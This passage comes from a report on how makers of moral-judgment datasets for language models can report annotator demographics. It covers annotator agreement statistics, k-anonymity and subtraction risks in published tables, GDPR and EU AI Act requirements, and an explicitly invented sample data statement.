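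Annotators can also agree less than a dataset's selection of items suggests. Machidon and colleagues used 500 items from ETHICS, yet nearly one in five probably split annotators who share a regional background. The rest of ETHICS is probably less divisive, because the researchers chose items that called for moral thought and left out many with obvious answers.

Where the objection does hold, it narrows the claim. Suppose 80% of a benchmark's items are uncontroversial and a model gets 99% of them right. On the other 20%, it guesses and gets half right. Its score is 89%:

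0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 50% = 89.2%

A developer could fairly say that the model can identify what almost everyone condemns. The claim that it matches human moral judgment would also cover the disputed items, on which it did no better than chance.

### Labels applied under a rulebook

A second objection is that annotators' backgrounds don't matter if they apply fixed rules. For example, a person doesn't need to share anyone's values to check whether a message contains a home address. This holds when the rules leave little to interpretation and trained people from different backgrounds reach the same labels. The resulting claim is then that the model follows the rules, in this case by labeling home addresses as the rulebook requires.

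Moral categories usually leave more room for interpretation. The tweets and Reddit comments in *Beyond Human Judgment* had trained annotators, and Skorski and Landowska report their agreement with a version of kappa that, for yes-or-no labels, converts directly to a percentage:

κ = 2 × observed agreement − 1

| Question | Tweets: kappa | Tweets: same answer | Reddit: kappa | Reddit: same answer |
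|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text express care or harm? | 0.71 | 86% | 0.67 | 84% |
| Does it express authority or subversion? | 0.52 | 76% | 0.78 | 89% |
| Does it have any moral content? | 0.34 | 67% | 0.38 | 69% |

The percentages are calculated from the published kappas. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so 67% is weak agreement for trained annotators. The rules clearly left them much to decide.

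The annotators' backgrounds may not have caused this disagreement, since some texts are ambiguous and people get tired. High agreement wouldn't prove that background is irrelevant, because similar people can share a reading of the rules that others would reject. A better test is to have teams from two countries learn the same rulebook and label the same texts. If their labels match, readers can worry much less about who the annotators were.

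If a company's policy defines what counts as disrespect towards parents, the labels also reflect the judgment of the people who wrote it, even when annotators follow the policy perfectly. Readers therefore need a description of the policy writers to check a claim that the model matches human morality, though they need no demographic information to check that it follows the policy.

### What demographics can't settle

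Even a complete description of the annotators doesn't show that they are typical. If 12 of 20 annotators in Brazil call an action wrong, the share in the wider group they came from could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, from random variation alone. If all 20 found the task through an English-language website, that wider group is the site's users in Brazil, not Brazilians in general. A reader needs to know how the researchers recruited people and how many refused, as well as who took part.

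The choice of items matters as much as the choice of annotators. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate language models' ethical competence and found that most focus on whether models match human judgments on carefully selected scenarios. A benchmark about borrowed money and rude remarks could have fully documented annotators from 50 countries and still give no information about whether models match human judgments on arranged marriage or euthanasia.

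Agreement on a verdict can also hide different reasons. In one item from Machidon and colleagues, someone asks whether a driver should pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across all items of this type, the annotators' most common explanation was "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. A model that reacts to the stolen car instead of the unpaid toll may give a different verdict from people in another case.

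Finally, it isn't obvious that a model should agree with people at all. Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi with an opinion survey, which reports what people believe without endorsing it. They point out that smoking in enclosed spaces was once normal in much of the world. A model trained on judgments from that time could agree with people of every country, age and political view and still give bad advice about smoking near children.

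## How to publish annotator demographics without exposing annotators

Dataset makers sometimes have good reasons to leave out annotator demographics. A supplier may not share the information, annotators may decline to answer, the pool may be so small that a description would identify people, or privacy law may restrict what the makers can collect. Each problem has at least a partial solution, but most solutions withhold some information from the reader.

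### When a supplier keeps the information

*AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) introduces a dataset of 4,568 real-world claims that annotators checked against evidence from the web. The annotators worked for Appen, an Australian company that supplies labelled data. According to the data statement, the 25 annotators had an average age of 42, and 64% were women. Appen did not share their locations or nationalities.

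This matters even for a fact-checking dataset. Annotators could mark a claim as cherry-picked, meaning it is technically true but leaves out important context, and noticing what is missing often takes local knowledge. The claims most often concern the United States (1,937), but 536 concern India and 293 concern Kenya, and a reader can't tell whether anyone from Kenya judged the Kenyan ones.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues built the annotation platform and supplied it to Appen. If Appen had agreed, they could have used the platform to ask annotators directly for their country in a short optional questionnaire. Dataset makers have the best chance of getting such an agreement before they sign the contract. The contract can require the supplier to ask the questions and pass on only totals, so that the dataset makers never learn who gave which answer.

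A small team may have little bargaining power. Schlichtkrull and colleagues spent €40,835 on annotation, which is a lot for a university group but probably not for a company like Appen. If the supplier refuses to share demographics, the team can at least report the refusal, as this one did. Readers then know whom to ask and that the information wasn't left out by mistake.

### When annotators decline to answer

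For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), Qian, Ross and colleagues had crowdworkers rewrite texts to change a demographic reference, for example from "women like shopping" to "men like shopping". The resulting dataset has 98,583 examples. After a task, workers could fill in a survey about their gender, ethnicity and age, and their pay didn't depend on whether they did.

The gender answer is missing for 46.1% of the annotations and the race answer for 47.0%. Annotators who reported being women made 28.4% of all annotations, or 53% of those with a gender answer. Depending on the missing answers, the share made by women could be anywhere from 28% to 75%.

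Qian and colleagues gave most of the work to annotators who had shown that they did it well, and the missing answers are also concentrated in that group. Gender is missing for 60.7% of the group's annotations, compared with about 13% of everyone else's (calculated from the published counts).

The paper also reports that only 4.4% of workers declined the race question, which seems hard to reconcile with 47.0% of annotations lacking an answer to it. One possible explanation is that the survey appeared after every task. A worker who answered it once and skipped it 500 times would count as having answered, although nearly all of her annotations would have no answer. If that is what happened, asking each worker once and linking the answer to all of their work would have filled many of the gaps.

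Some annotators will still decline to answer, and a dataset maker shouldn't force them to. A high refusal rate doesn't justify withholding the other annotators' answers, but the summary should then include how many people answered and what share of the judgments they made.

### When the pool is small

In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had nine people label 9,600 YouTube comments by whether they mention gender and, if so, whether negatively, positively or neutrally. Three annotators in each of India, Kenya and Nigeria each labelled all 3,200 comments from their own country. The paper describes the annotators by country team because individual descriptions could identify them, and it leaves sensitive traits out of its table of annotators' backgrounds.

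The paper still reports that all nine annotators were nationals of the country whose comments they labelled. It also gives age bands for each team and lists the languages that eight of the nine reported. Under the five-level scheme, country, language and age each count as "summary for the pool", and only ideology is absent.

The language list is useful even though it doesn't link languages to individuals. The Nigerian annotators reported English, Hausa and Yoruba, but an automatic tagger found Igbo in 7% of the Nigerian comments and Nigerian Pidgin in 18%. The annotators may well have known Pidgin without listing it, but readers have reason to be careful with the labels on Igbo comments, since Igbo wasn't on the list. One of Koch and colleagues' examples of disagreement is an Igbo phrase, *nwanyi oma* ("good woman").

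Reporting demographics by team doesn't fully hide individuals. Each team had one man and two women, so anyone who knows who was on a team can identify the man. Only one Nigerian was in their forties, and only one Kenyan was in their twenties. Koch and colleagues recruited through professional networks, whose members may know who took part.

Those colleagues would already know the man's gender and rough age, so they would learn little from the paper. The danger is in linking private information to a description that fits only one person. If the released files listed each annotator's age band beside their labels, a colleague could look up how the Nigerian in their forties judged 3,200 comments about men and women.

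Leaving out sensitive traits probably deprived readers of less information than it might seem. The Nigerian annotators agreed with each other much less than the Indian ones did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47 compared with 0.77), but readers couldn't have told whether religion or politics divided them even if those traits had been reported. As Koch and colleagues point out, three people differ in so many ways that nobody could attribute the disagreement to a particular trait.

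The ninth annotator, a member of the Kenyan team, didn't fill in the optional questionnaire, so the researchers described that person from their own knowledge. This completed the summary, but the annotator may not have wanted those details published. Reporting two of three answers for Kenya would have been safer.

### Measuring the risk with k-anonymity

A table of demographics is k-anonymous if each combination of traits it shows belongs to at least k people. If the largest such k is 1, at least one person has a combination that nobody else in the pool has.

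Suppose a moral dataset has 12 annotators, seven in Canada and five in India. The dataset maker asked for their age and politics and could publish this table:

| Country and age | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 18–29 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada, 30–44 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Canada, 45 or over | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| India, 18–29 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| India, 30–44 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| India, 45 or over | 0 | 1 | 0 |

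The table has 18 cells for 12 people, and eight of them are alone in their cell. Anyone who knows that a 52-year-old Canadian colleague worked on the dataset can learn from the table that he is on the political right. The dataset maker can reduce the risk by using wider age bands or by publishing separate totals for each field.

| What the dataset maker publishes | Smallest group | People alone in their group | What the reader loses |
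|---|---|---|---|
| Country, three age bands and ideology, all crossed | 1 | 8 | Nothing |
| The same with two age bands (under 30, 30 or over) | 1 | 6 | How many people were 45 or over |
| Ideology by country, with separate totals for three age bands | 1 | 1 | How age relates to country and politics |
| Separate totals for each field, with three age bands | 2 | 0 | How any of the fields relate to each other |
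| Separate totals for each field, with two age bands | 4 | 0 | Both the links between fields and the number of people 45 or over |

The safest version shows seven Canadians and five Indians; five people under 30 and seven aged 30 or over; and four people each on the left, in the centre and on the right. A reader can see that the pool was politically mixed, but not that only one of the five Indians was on the left. The wider age band also hides that only two people were 45 or over, so the reader can't tell how little the dataset shows about older people.

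A high k doesn't always protect people. The two Indians aged 30 to 44 share a cell, but both are on the right, so anyone who knows that one of them took part learns that person's politics. Before publishing, a dataset maker should check whether everyone in a cell gave the same sensitive answer.

Readers can also recover a hidden number by subtraction. If the dataset maker reports four left-wing annotators across Canada and India, and three in Canada, readers can work out that India has one. Qian and colleagues hid every category with 100 or fewer annotations to protect workers' identities. Because they hid several categories at once, subtraction gives only the combined total, which for race is 97 annotations.

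Their threshold is based on the number of annotations, though, while k-anonymity is based on the number of people. The table shows 614 annotations by workers who identified as both women and non-binary, and 613 of these came from the group that did most of the annotation. One worker could have made all 613. A threshold based on the number of workers would protect such a person better.

A larger pool makes it easier to publish demographics without exposing annotators, but only up to a point. PRISM has 1,500 annotators from 75 countries, an average of only 20 per country. Dividing each country's annotators into three age bands and three political groups would leave an average of about two people per cell.

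Annotator-level records carry the most risk because one identifier links all of a person's judgments. A dataset maker can release these records with only one broad trait, such as country, and publish the other traits as totals. Readers can then score a model separately for each country but not for each political group. The dataset maker can instead publish a separate set of aggregated labels for each large enough group. Anyone could then test a new model against the left-wing and right-wing labels without seeing individual records, but they couldn't combine politics with age or study disagreement within a group.

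The dataset maker can also share the full records only with researchers who agree to conditions, such as not trying to identify annotators. This preserves the most detail, but only approved researchers can see it, and the arrangement works only while someone is answering access requests.

### What the law restricts and what it requires

The GDPR gives extra protection to personal data that reveals political opinions, racial or ethnic origin, or religious or philosophical beliefs, among other things (*Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*). Of the four fields, only ideology is clearly on this list. But country and first language can together reveal ethnic origin. For example, someone from Turkey whose first language is Kurdish is probably Kurdish. Answers to a questionnaire about moral values might also count as revealing philosophical beliefs.

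Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *What is special category data?* that an organisation may still process data on the list, but only if an exception applies, and that explicit consent is one exception. *GDPR Article 9*, a summary by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, also lists research and statistics. Explicit consent is probably the simplest exception to use for an annotator survey.

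Leteno and colleagues cited privacy law in explaining why they collected so little about the ten students who worked on Histoires Morales. The law would probably have allowed them to ask about politics with explicit consent. But the students earned course credits for the work and may not have felt free to refuse, so the researchers had good reason to be cautious.

The main documentation list in the EU's AI Act, *Annex IV*, covers where training data came from, its main characteristics, how the developer selected it, and the labelling procedures. It doesn't mention who did the labelling. A regulator could argue that a proper account of labelling includes the labellers, but a developer could also describe only the instructions and quality checks. Developers must also document a system's accuracy for the groups it is meant to be used on, but this doesn't show whose judgments trained it.

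The European Commission's *Article 11* applies this documentation duty to high-risk AI systems, which makers of moral benchmarks usually don't supply. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* has a separate list of required documentation for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 added a rule on sensitive data, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Developers may exceptionally process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

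A developer might be able to use this rule to check internally whether labels lean towards one political group. The rule wouldn't allow the developer to release a file of annotators' politics, since other parties aren't allowed to access the data. Publication needs a different legal basis, such as explicit consent.

### When asking does more harm than good

A norm of reporting demographics could lead dataset makers to collect sensitive data just to fill in a form. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting political orientation for subjective tasks, but they also write that calls for more information shouldn't pressure researchers to collect sensitive data when it is unnecessary, unsafe or ethically inappropriate.

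While the AI Act amendments were still a proposal, the European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) warned that making sensitive data easier to process is especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination. EDF was writing about developers' bias checks, but a leaked file of annotators' politics or sexual orientation could do similar harm.

The four fields need different treatment. An age band is rarely dangerous to disclose, but in some countries a person could lose their job or their freedom over a record of their politics. If a dataset maker can't keep the answers safe, it is better not to ask and to write "not collected, for the annotators' safety". The dataset maker then can't make any claim about political balance.

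The objection to collecting demographic data is also strong when the answers would have no use, as when annotators only check messages for home addresses. It is weaker when a dataset's makers want to claim that a model agrees with people in general. In either case, the objection doesn't excuse a paper from reporting which demographic data were collected.

### Categories that don't travel

Fixed demographic categories can mean little outside the country they come from. Qian and colleagues took their race and ethnicity categories from the US Census and acknowledge the limitations of doing so. Under those categories, a Tamil from Chennai and a Korean from Seoul are both "Asian". OpenAI's labeller survey had a similar problem with the label "Southeast Asian".

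A left–right scale has the same weakness. In some countries, parties divide mainly over region, religion or ethnicity, and a person may have firm political views that don't fit on the scale. Without an option to say so, such people will probably choose the middle, and the dataset will appear to have more moderates than it does.

Local questions describe people better, but their answers are harder to compare across countries. A dataset maker can ask the same left–right question everywhere, let people answer that the scale doesn't fit, and add a local question where it helps. Publishing the exact wording and the results by country lets readers decide which comparisons make sense. But reporting by country makes the groups smaller, so a pool large enough for one set of totals may be too small to split without exposing annotators.

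Country, age and first language are easier to compare across countries than ideology. Koch and colleagues list Sheng, Kikuyu, Kamba and Luo among the languages of their Kenyan annotators, and a Kenyan reader learns much more from that list than from "African languages".

### The order of work

Dataset creators have to make most of these decisions before annotation starts, because they can't easily find hundreds of former crowdworkers a year later to ask how old they were.

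The choice of demographic fields depends on what the dataset maker hopes to claim. For example, someone who only wants to compare two countries could leave out ideology if they disclose the omission in the paper and make no claim about politics.

Each demographic question needs an option to decline, and pay shouldn't depend on the answer. Dataset makers who plan to publish age bands should ask annotators for a band rather than a date of birth, so that there is less to leak.

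Annotators who agree to label scenarios haven't thereby agreed to have their politics published, so the consent form should ask about publication separately and explain whether their answers will appear as totals or in a row beside each judgment. The annotators for *A View From Somewhere* gave this kind of permission for their nationality and ancestry. People can withdraw their consent under the GDPR, but nobody can recall a file that other people have already downloaded, which is another reason to prefer totals for sensitive fields.

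If a supplier recruits the annotators, the contract should name the demographic fields, state who asks the questions and in what form the answers will arrive, and set a date for deleting the original answers. The dataset maker should also choose a minimum group size before seeing the answers, because they may otherwise be tempted to lower it to include an interesting group that is too small.

After collecting the answers, the dataset maker counts the people in every group that the tables would show, merges groups that are too small, and checks that nobody can work out a hidden number by subtraction. Finally, the dataset maker reports how many people declined each question and how much of the labelling those people did.

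### An example of a complete statement

The finished statement can be short. This invented example describes the annotators of a dataset of everyday moral scenarios, such as a nurse reporting her brother for cheating. The dataset's creators decided in advance not to report any group of fewer than five people.

> In March 2026, 60 adults judged 1,500 scenarios written in English. Each scenario received ten judgments, and nobody made more than 3% of the total. A survey company invited 240 people in Kenya and Ireland and paid everyone who took part at the same rate, whether or not they answered questions about themselves. All 60 agreed to the release described here. Thirty-six live in Kenya and 24 in Ireland; 35 grew up in Kenya, 19 in Ireland and 6 elsewhere. English is the first language of 22, Swahili of 13, Kikuyu of 9 and another language of 16, and all passed a reading test in English.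 Twenty-two were 18 to 29, 21 were 30 to 44, 12 were 45 or over, and 5 declined to give their age. Annotators placed themselves on a political scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and could decline or answer that the scale didn't fit. In Kenya, 8 chose 0 to 3, 12 chose 4 to 6, 7 chose 7 to 10, and 9 gave no position. In Ireland, the numbers were 8, 6, 5 and 5. The 14 people who gave no position made 31% of all judgments. The dataset lists each judgment with a random identifier and the annotator's country of residence. The other fields are available only as the totals above, so users can compare Kenya with Ireland but can't test whether judgments differ by first language, age or politics.
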